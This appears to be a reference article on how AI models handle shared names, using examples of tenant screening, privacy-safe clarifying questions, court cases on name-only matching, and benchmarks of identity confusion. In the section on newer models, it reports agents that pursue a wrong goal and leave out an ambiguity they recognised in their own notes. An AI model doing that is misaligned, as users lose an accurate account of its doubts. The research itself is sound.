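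Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic describes it as a detailed account of the values and behaviour it intends for its model Claude, with a crucial role in training. *Claude's Constitution* discusses how Claude should balance helpfulness to its "principals", which are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. When a landlord asks about the caretaker, the caretaker is not a principal, so any protection for him has to come from something other than helpfulness, such as Claude's ethics, which the constitution covers in another section.

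Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific subjects, such as medical advice, cybersecurity requests, attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, and connections to other software. Mistaken identity is not among Anthropic's examples, but it would suit this format well. Anthropic says such guidelines often contain knowledge Claude lacks by default, and a guideline on names could include how often users turn out to mean an unlisted person.

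### When the model cannot ask

An AI overview appears as soon as someone searches, so the system can't first ask who is meant. It can describe several people separately or leave a claim out. Readers lose relatively little when it leaves out an accusation, because links to the original pages appear below the overview. If Google's overview of Ashley MacIsaac had covered only his music, people looking for the other man's convictions could still have found the news reports.

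Some models write answers for another program instead of a person. OpenAI notes that such programs typically need the output in a precise format, and that the model can't tell whether there is a separate user. If a tenant-screening program expects "yes" or "no" in a field for criminal convictions, a clarifying question may cause an error or end up in the report. The developer should provide a third option for when the person's identity is unclear, and make sure the program doesn't treat it as a "yes".

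Agents that work unattended have more freedom in when to ask. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) describes always-on agents that have their own computers and work across the apps a user connects. An agent like this can carry on with other tasks and save its question until the user returns. The delay may be several hours, but that is usually less harmful than a false accusation.

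Mistakes also add up when an agent works through a list. If it screens 1,000 job applicants and has a 99% chance of identifying each one correctly, it will attach the wrong person's history to about ten of them.

An agent that mistakes one person for another can also do harm, for instance by emailing a job rejection to the wrong Edrik Vansholme. OpenAI asked its models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, and gave sending an email as an example. Its always-on agents go through a separate check before they act. A developer could use a similar check to confirm that the recipient's address belongs to the person in the user's instructions, and hold the email if it doesn't.

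### Background checks

A landlord checking an applicant can usually answer a model's questions, since she has the application form. But if the model describes an arsonist with the applicant's name and asks, "Is this your applicant?", she may say yes because the name matches and she has little else to judge by. It is safer for the model to ask for the applicant's town or date of birth before it mentions any conviction, and then to compare her answer with the court record rather than leave that to her.

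If the landlord doesn't have the detail, she can ask the applicant, who knows whether he has ever lived in Marrowgate. Her question also gives him a chance to learn that a search has turned up somebody else's record. People rarely find out what an AI system has said about them, and this partly solves that problem, but only if the landlord chooses to ask.

An automated check should report a conviction only when several details match. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made the same point about companies that compile background reports, in an opinion on name-only matching that it has since withdrawn. Two people can share both a name and a date of birth, as the US voting records showed, so for a common name the check should also match a further detail, such as a previous address.

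### When a question reveals private information

A clarifying question can itself disclose personal information. "Do you mean the caretaker in Lower Quenby or the man from Marrowgate who went to prison for arson?" gives the user two towns, an occupation and a conviction. A stalker who knew only the caretaker's name would learn where he lives and what he does, even if the stalker never replied.

A model can ask an open question such as "Which town does he live in?" without revealing where a private person lives, because the user has to supply the information. But a persistent user could suggest one town after another and see which one gets an answer, so the model should not react differently when a guess is right.

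Mowshowitz reports that the new version of OpenAI's rules puts more emphasis on the risk of exposing private personal information when it explains the purpose of the highest-level rules, which users and developers cannot override. A model that followed those rules would have to apply them to its questions as well as its answers. Listing the people a name could refer to is usually harmless when they are public figures, since anyone can look up, for example, that one Michael Jordan is a scientist.

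Open questions also pose a privacy risk, because they encourage the user to share details about someone who hasn't agreed to it. The landlord might paste in the whole application form, including the applicant's salary and medical needs. The model should instead ask for one specific detail, the least sensitive one that would separate the candidates. For example, a town is better than a home address, and an age is often enough and reveals less than a full date of birth.

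Sometimes the model can work out who is meant from earlier conversations. If the landlord has mentioned that she lets flats in Lower Quenby, she more likely means the caretaker. Mowshowitz writes that, under the new Model Spec, models should use such context silently or naturally when possible, without giving away private information. This saves the user a question and is usually fine for harmless facts. It is riskier for an accusation, because the user can't correct an assumption she doesn't know the model has made.

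### The case against frequent questions

Most people who type a well-known name mean the well-known person, and they would find it irritating to confirm this every time. Users who have answered many pointless questions may also start to reply without thinking, and type "yes" to the one question that matters. Some will switch to a chatbot that asks fewer questions, even if it makes more mistakes about other people.

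The cost rule already addresses much of this objection. If the fact is harmless and there is a 95% chance that the user means the famous person, the expected cost of a mistake is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the model should answer without asking. It should ask only when the candidates would lead to different answers and a mistake would matter. For example, if a user asks whether Vansholme ever played professional football and neither man did, the model doesn't need to ask which one they mean.

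The stronger objection is that users may reply without thinking, which is another reason to ask for a detail, such as the person's town, instead of a confirmation. A user can type "yes" without reading the question, but has to think to name a town. The reply may still be wrong, so before saying that someone has a criminal conviction, the model should check whether the town also fits another person with the same name.

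A model can also ask fewer questions by reusing the answers it has already received. Once the landlord has said that her applicant lives in Lower Quenby, the model shouldn't ask again when she mentions him later in the conversation. However, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may lose the earlier part of a very long conversation without the user knowing. If the landlord's answer has been lost, asking for the town again is better than guessing.

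The model can often answer part of the question before it knows who is meant. If the landlord asks how to check Edrik Vansholme's application, the model can explain which references to request and how to verify his income, since that advice is the same for both men with that name. It needs to know which man applied only if its answer would mention prison.

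## How should a model tell the reader that it is unsure who is meant?

A model can't always ask who is meant, and the user's reply may not settle it. If the model answers anyway, it has to tell the reader about the remaining doubt. Suppose a landlord asks about Edrik Vansholme, a caretaker in Lower Quenby who wants to rent her flat, and the model has found the court report about the arsonist from Marrowgate. It could add any of these to its answer:

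- a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes"
- a hedge on the fact, such as "he may have been convicted of arson"
- an identity note, such as "this record belongs to a man of the same name in Marrowgate, and I found nothing linking the two"

*U-Lens* (2026), a study of how to support users when long answers are uncertain, notes that such wording can change how much readers trust and rely on a model. But the landlord can learn what the model is unsure about only from the identity note.

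### Why a hedge can make the error worse

A general warning appears with correct and incorrect answers alike, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. Bing's summary of Jeffery Battle, which confused two men, carried a notice that AI had generated it, but the notice didn't help readers tell them apart.

"He may have been convicted" wrongly casts doubt on the conviction and takes the man's identity for granted. The court report is accurate, and an Edrik Vansholme did go to prison for arson, but the model doesn't know whether he is the landlord's applicant.

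A careful landlord would then check the conviction. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month and found, in *When Should I Trust This?*, that looking for more information online was among the most common ways to check an answer. The landlord would search for the name and the crime, find the court report, and decide that the model had been too cautious. She might go from thinking the chance was even to being almost certain of something false.

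The identity note instead prompts her to check who the man is. Comparing his age or address with her applicant's could reveal the mistake.

### How newspapers and Wikipedia tell people apart

Newspapers have long printed a defendant's age and part of the address next to the name, as in "Edrik Vansholme, 43, of Tanner Street, Marrowgate". English courts help reporters do this by normally having defendants' addresses given in open court, and US newspapers often add a middle name. These details let readers who know a different Edrik Vansholme tell that he isn't the defendant, and readers see them before they reach the crime because they are in the same sentence as the name. The details don't express doubt, since the reporter knows who was in the dock.

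The method fails when the details fit both people, as they did for the two Harold Newsteads in Camberwell. It can also mislead if a model copies only the format. "Edrik Vansholme, 43, a caretaker from Lower Quenby, served four years for arson" merges the two men more convincingly than a bare name would, because it looks like careful court reporting. A reporter adds details about a person he has already identified, but a model starts with only a name, so it has to take the identifying details from the same source as the crime.

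A Wikipedia disambiguation page lists the articles that a shared name could refer to, with a few words about each person. Editors also put short notes at the top of articles, such as "Not to be confused with" followed by a link, so a reader who has landed on the wrong page can find out before reading the article.

These notes generally point to other articles, so they rarely help private people. An article about the arsonist would not mention that a school caretaker shares his name.

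Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living people offers more protection. It tells editors to remove contentious claims that are unsourced or poorly sourced without waiting for a discussion. For people who aren't public figures, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion of a crime unless a court has convicted the person. The policy also bars editors from using court records to support claims about living people. This also keeps an editor from finding a matching name in a court file and adding the conviction to the wrong biography.

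An editor who follows this policy deletes a doubtful accusation rather than hedging it with "may have". That is also a good default for a model writing a general profile.

### The "potential match" at a car dealership

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a well-known US Supreme Court case about credit reports, a cautious label failed to protect people. TransUnion is one of the three big US credit bureaus, which compile records on how people handle money. In 2002 it began offering businesses a check against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The Court explained that the software compared only first and last names. If both matched, TransUnion added an alert to the person's credit report.

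On February 27, 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a Nissan Maxima. He and his wife had chosen a colour and negotiated a price when the dealership ran a credit check, which returned the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". OFAC is the Treasury office that keeps the list. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy it in her name.

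Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The company sent him a copy that left out the alert, then told him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

The alert was literally true because it only compared two names, without identifying the customer as the person on the list. But the text that the court quotes included no date of birth or address for the listed person, so the salesman had no such details to compare with Ramirez's. He also had little reason to assume that Ramirez was someone else, since doing business with anyone on the list is generally illegal, while turning Ramirez away could lose the dealership only one sale.

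Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters in the first seven months of 2011. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

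In 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. It held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people could sue over the inaccurate alerts in federal court, because theirs were the only reports TransUnion had sent to businesses. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files but had not proved that anyone outside the company saw them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that someone writes and leaves in a desk drawer.

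TransUnion argued that calling the 1,853 people a "potential match" was at worst misleading, not technically false. Kavanaugh replied that the harm of being labelled a "potential terrorist" is closely related to that of being labelled a "terrorist". The court was ruling on whether the 1,853 had suffered enough harm to sue, and it assumed that TransUnion had broken the law.

"Potential match", like "may have been convicted", expresses doubt but gives the reader no way to resolve it, and a reader with something to lose will treat the doubt as a reason to say no.

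### A more specific note

A company that ran background checks for Little League, the US youth baseball organisation, did better. Keith Erickson had volunteered to coach his son's team. When the company searched for his name, it found a registered sex offender in Pennsylvania. The offender was Erickson's estranged father, who had the same name.

First Advantage warned Little League in a background report that a record was "matched by First Name, Last Name ONLY" and might belong to someone else. It told the league to compare the personal details and photographs on the state's website before deciding. In *Erickson v. First Advantage Background Services Corp* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that the report was accurate because it was factually correct and unlikely to mislead its intended user, both of which the court required.

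The judges warned that companies could not rely on "vague equivocations", such as a statement that a criminal history might not be completely accurate. The note about Erickson differed because it explained how the company had found the record and what the reader had to do next. Little League had also agreed in advance to receive name-only matches and check them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenant has made no such agreement, so the model has to explain in its note that it matched the record by name only and that the reader needs to check it.

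Even with this note, the report harmed Erickson. He withdrew from coaching out of humiliation, before it was clear that anyone at Little League had seen the report. He and his wife changed the family's surname, and he had to explain why to others in his military chain of command. The company could probably have avoided this harm. It had Erickson's date of birth, and its database included the birth years of offenders in Pennsylvania, but it compared only the names because it lacked the complete dates. Comparing the birth years would have removed the doubt, since a father and son can't have the same one, and good wording is a poor substitute for that check.

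The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a stricter view of name-only matching in its advisory opinion of November 2021. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *CFPB affirms name-only matching practices violate FCRA* (2021), the bureau considered a name insufficient without other information, such as an address, date of birth or Social Security number. The bureau added in its *Statement regarding the advisory opinion to curb false identity matching* that this was not a new interpretation, because courts had repeatedly reached the same conclusion.

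The bureau's opinion is hard to reconcile with the ruling against Erickson, but the two considered different questions. The bureau asked whether a company's matching method was reasonable. The Eleventh Circuit held that the method doesn't matter unless the resulting report is inaccurate, and a clear note can keep a report accurate.

The bureau withdrew its opinion on May 12, 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance. According to the National Consumer Law Center's reference page *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau did not dispute the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. The accuracy requirement itself still applies.

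### What readers do with expressions of doubt

No recent experiment on AI and uncertainty tested notes telling readers that a name could refer to more than one person. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest, with a task in which a person tells an AI model which puzzle pieces to place. The person can see the target pattern, and the model can see 24 available pieces. "The pink spiral piece" may describe two of them, much as a name may fit two people.

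The researchers showed recordings of this task to 210 participants in the UK and asked whether they would accept the model's moves. Each participant saw one of five versions. The model had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
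| The description plus hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message plus a view of the model's workspace | 65% | 30% |

Participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones when they had only the original message. The model often described its choice vaguely, and sometimes it just repeated the instruction, which is a bit like answering a question about "Edrik Vansholme" with facts about "Edrik Vansholme" without saying which one is meant. A precise description helped people catch errors, even though they thought the model sounded just as confident as before. This supports the newspapers' method, which relies on identifying details rather than expressions of doubt.

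Hedges helped further, but only when the researchers decided where to put them using the correct answers, which a real model doesn't have. When the model's own uncertainty determined the placement, hedges went on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Participants' acceptance of those correct moves fell from 87% to 49%. Their acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. That rise may be due to chance, but people may also have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the model was sure.

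The models were also poor at detecting when pieces were easy to confuse. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on sets in which the wrong pieces looked more and more like the right one. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 percentage points with each step, but the models' stated uncertainty barely rose. In many cases, a model switched to a look-alike and reported almost the same confidence as before.

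If the same is true of namesakes, a developer shouldn't rely on the model's confidence to decide when to add a note. It would be safer to compare the identifying details in the sources and require a note whenever those details don't connect a damaging fact to the person in question.

The puzzle differs from a question about a tenant. Participants judged recordings, so nothing depended on their choices. They also knew which piece they wanted, whereas the landlord doesn't know whether her applicant is an arsonist. But she does know his town and probably his age, so she could compare them with a description that includes those details.

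Labels that show only how confident a model is seem to have little effect on readers. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, maths or medicine. Some saw a sign of high confidence, such as "85%", and others a sign of low confidence, such as "30%". On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is very small given that the low-confidence label meant the answer was probably wrong.

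Part of the problem may be that people disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought that a "very confident" model had already double-checked its answer. When people share a name, the percentage could also refer to who is meant. If a model is "85% confident" that Edrik Vansholme went to prison, the landlord can't tell whether the remaining 15% is doubt about the conviction or about which Edrik Vansholme it involved.

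Sources are more useful, but they can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, cites earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people find errors, and others in which citations increased trust even when the support was weak. A biography that mixes up two people can cite a genuine court report. The interviewees in the study by Warren and colleagues preferred short excerpts next to each claim because they didn't always have time to open links. For a crime, the excerpt should include the offender's age and town as well as the sentence about the conviction, which alone would show only that someone with that name was convicted.

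### Rewriting a merged biography

Suppose the landlord uses a screening tool that can't ask follow-up questions. She enters her applicant's name, job and town, and requests a short profile that includes any criminal record. The tool finds a school newsletter about the caretaker, the court report about the arsonist, and a list of darts winners with Edrik Vansholme's name on it. It writes:

"Edrik Vansholme, 43, is a school caretaker in Lower Quenby and a successful darts player, but he may have served four years in prison for arson. Important information is worth verifying."

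Every line needs work.

| Original line | Problem | Better line |
|---|---|---|
| "Edrik Vansholme, 43, is a school caretaker in Lower Quenby." | The age comes from the court report. | "According to a school newsletter, Edrik Vansholme is a primary school caretaker in Lower Quenby." |
| "He is also a successful darts player." | The list of winners gives only a name. | Leave it out. |
| "However, he may have served four years in prison for arson." | The doubt is about the man, not the conviction. | "I found no criminal record that I can link to him. A court report concerns a man of the same name, aged 43, from Marrowgate. It doesn't mention Lower Quenby or a school. The Marrowgate man served four years for arson." |
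| "Please verify important information." | The landlord doesn't know what to verify. | "Don't treat this as your applicant's record unless his date of birth and past addresses match the court's." |

The new version gives the arsonist's age and town because the landlord can check both. It leaves out his street, his family and the details of the fire, which wouldn't help her identify him. The note comes before the conviction, so when she reads about the arson she already knows it may concern someone else.

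"I found nothing linking them" is true whether or not he is the arsonist. "He has no criminal record" would be too strong, because the tool searched only a few pages. So would "He is a different man", because the arsonist could have moved to Lower Quenby after leaving prison.

If the landlord had also entered a date of birth that ruled out the arsonist, the tool should not mention him. It could write only that it found no criminal record it could link to the applicant. If several details matched, it should state the conviction and list those details, so that she or the applicant could challenge them. If she had asked only what the applicant does for a living, the first line would be a complete answer.

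A note saying which person is meant doesn't help when the model has mistaken someone's role in an event. The court reporter Ilsabet Corrowby has no criminal namesake, so a sentence distinguishing her from one would only confuse readers. The model needs to state her role correctly, as in "Ilsabet Corrowby covered the poisoning trial for her newspaper."

### When a note gets lost or does harm

People copy parts of answers, and a separate disclaimer at the end of the page is much easier to lose than a detail in the sentence itself. The landlord might paste "served four years for arson" into an email to her business partner without the disclaimer. A screenshot may cut the disclaimer off, and another program may shorten the whole profile to one line. The rewritten answer therefore uses "The Marrowgate man served four years for arson" instead of "He served four years for arson", so anyone who copies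 that sentence also copies the detail that separates the two men.

Even the complete answer could mislead a model later trained on it, because it places the caretaker's name, his school and an arson conviction within a few lines of each other. Models can learn which words occur together without learning how they are related, so publishing many such notes might strengthen the association they are meant to prevent. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason not to put identity notes on public pages unless readers are already confusing the two people.

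The landlord also learns from the note about an arson she might never have connected with her applicant. Google's later overviews about Ashley MacIsaac and the Munich publisher had the same drawback, because they repeated the accusations in order to correct them. Like the car salesman, the landlord loses very little by being overcautious. If she has twenty applicants, she may choose one whose profile doesn't mention arson, and the caretaker would lose a home.

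With the numbers from the earlier landlord example, describing both men is better than leaving the conviction out only if the chance that she blames the wrong one is below 3.4%. The example assumed 2%, which now looks optimistic. In the puzzle study, people accepted 30% of the wrong moves even when they could see the model's workspace. That figure doesn't carry over directly to court records, but it gives little reason to expect that landlords would make mistakes less than 3.4% of the time.

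For these reasons, a model that can't find out who is meant should usually leave the conviction out of a tenant's profile, even if it could write a very good note about the uncertainty. It can tell the landlord that its search can't establish whether someone has a criminal record, and suggest an official check that uses the applicant's date of birth. A note is more suitable when the landlord has already seen the court report and asks whether it is about her applicant. She already knows about the arson, and needs the age and town that might show it was someone else.

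## How can this behaviour be tested?

Whether a model should answer, ask or leave a claim out depends on how often it picks the wrong person, and the figures in the landlord example were assumptions. Researchers have built several tests that measure parts of the problem. Most use people famous enough to have a Wikipedia page and questions whose answers would harm nobody.

### Questions with several right answers

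To build AmbigDocs, Lee and colleagues searched Wikipedia's lists of identical names for pairs of pages on similar subjects. A language model then wrote a question that the two pages answer differently, and the researchers added answers from other pages with the same name. This produced 36,098 questions about people, places and organisations, with about three answers each. The model under test receives a question and up to five passages. It should give every answer and make clear which person, place or organisation each one refers to.

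One test question is when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 gave both full names with the right dates. Llama 2 7B wrote that "Senator Grundy" served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

That is classed as a merged answer. A complete answer matches every fact to the right person, and a partial answer does so for only some of the people. The other two classes are ambiguous answers and no answer. The table shows how often models gave complete and merged answers, first with plain instructions and then with two sample answers in the prompt.

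| Model | Complete | Complete, with samples | Merged | Merged, with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 58.6% | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 43.5% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.2% | 18.6% |

These models are now several generations old, but the scoring method has a weakness that would affect newer ones too. A program checks whether the reply contains words from each answer and words that distinguish each person, but not whether each answer is matched to the right person. A reply that swapped the two men's details, such as "The Lower Quenby man served four years for arson, and the Marrowgate man is a school caretaker", would therefore count as complete. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and found no swaps in the 600 replies they read, but a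 test about criminal records would still need a stricter check.

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, built a similar test called WhoQA. Each of its 5,152 questions is about one property, such as occupation or date of birth, of several people or things that share a name. The passages supplied with "What is George Washington's occupation?" describe the US president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. The researchers first gave models one passage at a time, then all the passages together, and finally all the passages with sample answers and a notice that they conflict.

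| Model | One passage | All passages | All passages, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |

The first column shows that the models could read the passages, so the shared names must have caused most of the later errors. But WhoQA gives a clarifying question a score of zero, the same as a wrong guess. The researchers read questions on which GPT-3.5 had missed every answer and found that it had declined to answer 99% of them, often explaining that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant. Qwen1.5 72B often just picked one person, which the researchers consider more worrying, and for a landlord's question it certainly would be.

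In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models, all from 2024, on AmbigDocs. With every passage in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave all the right answers 54.2% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B 41.2%. The researchers then gave each passage to a separate copy of the model, had the copies debate, and combined their answers. This raised the scores to 58.2%, 63.0% and 52.7%. A reply passed if it contained every right answer and no planted false one, even if it didn't explain which answer belonged to whom. A merged answer could therefore pass, so these scores aren't comparable with the share of complete answers in the original study.

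Wang and colleagues also varied how many passages supported each answer. When one person had a single passage and the other had up to three, accuracy with the ordinary prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to leave out the person with less coverage. The caretaker would be at the same disadvantage if a search found one school newsletter and three reports of the arson trial.

### A score for biographies that describe nobody

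The biography of Dick Hanley mixed up two men but still scored 100% on FActScore, which checks each claim separately. Chiang and Lee designed D-FActScore to catch such errors by checking claims in groups:

D-FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ Σₐ 1[a is supported by Cᵢ]

Here y is the text and |A| is the number of claims in it. Each group i contains the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, and Cᵢ is the source page of the real person who best fits that group. The inner sum runs over the claims a in the group, and 1[…] equals 1 if the page supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

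Suppose a model writes: "Edrik Vansholme is a caretaker at a primary school in Lower Quenby. He is 43 and served four years in prison for arson." This contains five claims:

| Claim | True of someone with the name | True of the caretaker |
|---|---|---|
| He is a caretaker | Yes | Yes |
| He works at a primary school | Yes | Yes |
| He works in Lower Quenby | Yes | Yes |
| He is 43 | Yes | No |
| He served four years for arson | Yes | No |

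FActScore is 5/5, or 100%. A reader would take all five claims to be about one man, but at most three are true of the same man, the caretaker, so D-FActScore is 3/5, or 60%. If the second sentence began "Another Edrik Vansholme, from Marrowgate, is 43", the reader would know there were two men. The text would then contain six claims, each true of the man it seems to describe, and would score 100% on both measures.

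The choice between FActScore and D-FActScore can change which model ranks higher. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama-2-13b-chat scored higher than Tulu, another open model, on FActScore (94.8% to 91.9%) but lower on D-FActScore (78.4% to 83.2%). Llama copied its sources more closely, but Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name. ChatGPT scored highest on both metrics, with 98.3% on FActScore and 92.1% on D-FActScore.

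D-FActScore gives every claim the same weight. A biography with 19 correct claims about the caretaker and one wrong one would score 95%, whether the wrong claim was about the arson conviction or a darts trophy.

### What newer models do

No scores on these three tests seem to be available for the models of late 2026, but some recent studies tested related skills. *When Names Cross Scripts*, the study of historical people from the Mongol world, asked models whether two names referred to the same person or to different people, and let them answer that they couldn't tell. The table shows the results for 316 pairs when the models saw only the names.

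| Model | Declined to decide | Correct, of all pairs | Correct, when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.9% | 4.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.0% | 6.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.2% | 16.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.6% | 35.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 67.1% | 67.1% |

The small Qwen model scored far higher than the others on ordinary accuracy because it always guessed, while the others got no credit when they declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive to guess for hallucinations. The last column is a better guide for choosing a model for tenant checks.

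When the researchers added historical evidence for 108 of the pairs, the other four models got at least 99% right. Qwen got 88%, and all 13 of its errors treated two different people as one. It had kept ten of those pairs apart when given the evidence without the names, so the names seem to have caused those ten errors.

These results are encouraging, but every prompt asked whether two people were the same and offered "can't tell" as an answer, which a landlord's question wouldn't do. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect on their own that they need more information. Each of its 210 questions describes a little-known person or thing using only features that also fit a better-known one. The model can search, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, or answer.

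GPT-5, the best of 17 models tested, answered 13.7% of the questions correctly, and 67.9% when the researchers supplied the missing details. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it was forced to ask eight questions before answering, so it could use clarification but rarely sought enough of it. Asking often was not sufficient either, since GPT-4o-mini asked in 74% of its turns and answered only 7.1% correctly.

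Those scores exaggerate how badly models do in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking. The test also can't detect a model that asks when it doesn't need to, because every question is ambiguous.

More recent models still tend to guess without saying so, at least in other kinds of work. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave agents data-science tasks with more than one possible goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 pursued a wrong goal without mentioning the ambiguity in 39% to 63% of runs. Even when an agent recognised the ambiguity in its working notes, it rarely mentioned it in its final answer. A test of shared names should therefore score what the user reads, because the user can't act on a doubt that appears only in the model's notes.

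In July 2026, Żatuchin asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities (*Who Gets Named*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 140 of 600 requests by asking which Dublin, Warsaw or Amsterdam the user meant, and the other three models never did. Many users would find that question unnecessary, so a test needs clear requests as well as ambiguous ones.

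### What these tests leave out

AmbigDocs, WhoQA and the biographies all rely on Wikipedia, so they provide little evidence about how models handle the names of people it doesn't cover, such as most caretakers and bookkeepers. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which tests searches for people, checks results against the web and warns that this method may under-evaluate people with little online presence. None of these tests checks whether a model recognises that the user means somebody it has no information about.

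They also rarely cover spellings as close as "Jeffery" and "Jeffrey" Battle. *When Names Cross Scripts* includes seven pairs with misleadingly similar names, and models handled these pairs well when they had evidence. However, the people in it are long dead and its sources are scholarly. Role swaps are missing altogether, as are most ordinary conversations, in which a user gives a detail in one message and asks about the person three messages later.

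Finally, these tests treat a wrong birthplace and a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime as equally bad. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) comes closer to the test that shared names need. It labels each task with the kind of ambiguity, the safe response and the risk of the action, from low for opening the wrong document to critical for deleting something. But it covers what agents do with files, contacts and accounts, rather than what models tell people about somebody's past.

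### A proposed test

The following design is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it. It uses invented people and a fixed collection of documents about them, with five types of prompt:

| Type | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear name | "What does Tamsel Okerwright do?", with pages about one baker | Answer without asking |
| Ambiguous name | "Has Edrik Vansholme been to prison?", with pages about both men | Ask for a detail, such as his town |
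| Clarified by context | The same question, after the user has mentioned that he is the caretaker in Lower Quenby | Report no conviction that it can link to him, without asking |
| Unlisted person | The same question about a piano teacher in Hallowmere, with pages about the other two men | Explain that it found nothing about this man |
| Role swap | "Who is Ilsabet Corrowby?", with her articles about the poisoning trial | Describe her as the reporter |

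Each prompt should have a harmless version and a damaging one, such as a question about darts and a question about prison. If a model distinguishes between the two Vansholmes in one version but not the other, the subject of the question must have caused the difference. Some prompts should also use slightly different spellings of the name, and some should put the identifying detail several messages before the question.

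The test should also include prompts where the accusation is true. If the landlord says her applicant is 43 and used to live at the Marrowgate address in the court report, the model should tell her about the arson. Without such prompts, a model could get full marks by never mentioning a crime.

A second model can play the user, but it should be given only the information a real landlord would have. For example, it could have the applicant's name, age, job and previous town, but not his criminal record. If the tested model asks "Which Edrik Vansholme?", the simulated landlord should reply "the one who applied for my flat". Otherwise, the tested model could get credit for a vague question only because the simulated landlord had information a real one would lack.

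The results should include six separate measures:

- **Merged answers:** the share of replies that attribute facts about two people to one.
- **Wrong-person answers:** the share of replies about somebody other than the person the user meant, or that give that person someone else's role.
- **Needless questions:** the share of clear or clarified prompts to which the model responds with a question about who is meant.
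- **Useful questions:** the share of its clarifying questions that the user can answer and that leave only one candidate.
- **Withheld answers:** the share of prompts where the model had enough information but didn't answer.
- **Calibration:** how well the model's stated probabilities match who the user meant.

A test of calibration should have the model give a probability for each candidate and for "someone else". The *Brier score* adds up the squared errors in these probabilities, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Suppose the landlord means the arsonist. A model that gives 0.9 to the caretaker, 0.1 to the arsonist and 0 to someone else scores 0.9² + 0.9² + 0² = 1.62. A model that gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 scores 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.62. Both models give the caretaker the highest probability, but the second scores better because it gives him less and the arsonist more.

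This measure works only if the test's designer decides in advance how often simulated users mean each person. If those users mean the caretaker half the time, a model that always assigns the caretaker a 90% probability is overconfident. The designer could tell the model these proportions, or set them to match how often real users mean each sort of person.

### Scoring 50 clear and 50 ambiguous prompts

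A small version of the test might have 50 clear prompts and 50 ambiguous ones. The user means the most famous person with the name in 30 of the ambiguous prompts and somebody else in the other 20. Of the four models tested, one always answers about the most famous person, one always asks who the user means, one usually asks only when it needs to, and one refuses to discuss anybody. In this example, every clarifying question on an ambiguous prompt gets a reply that identifies the person.

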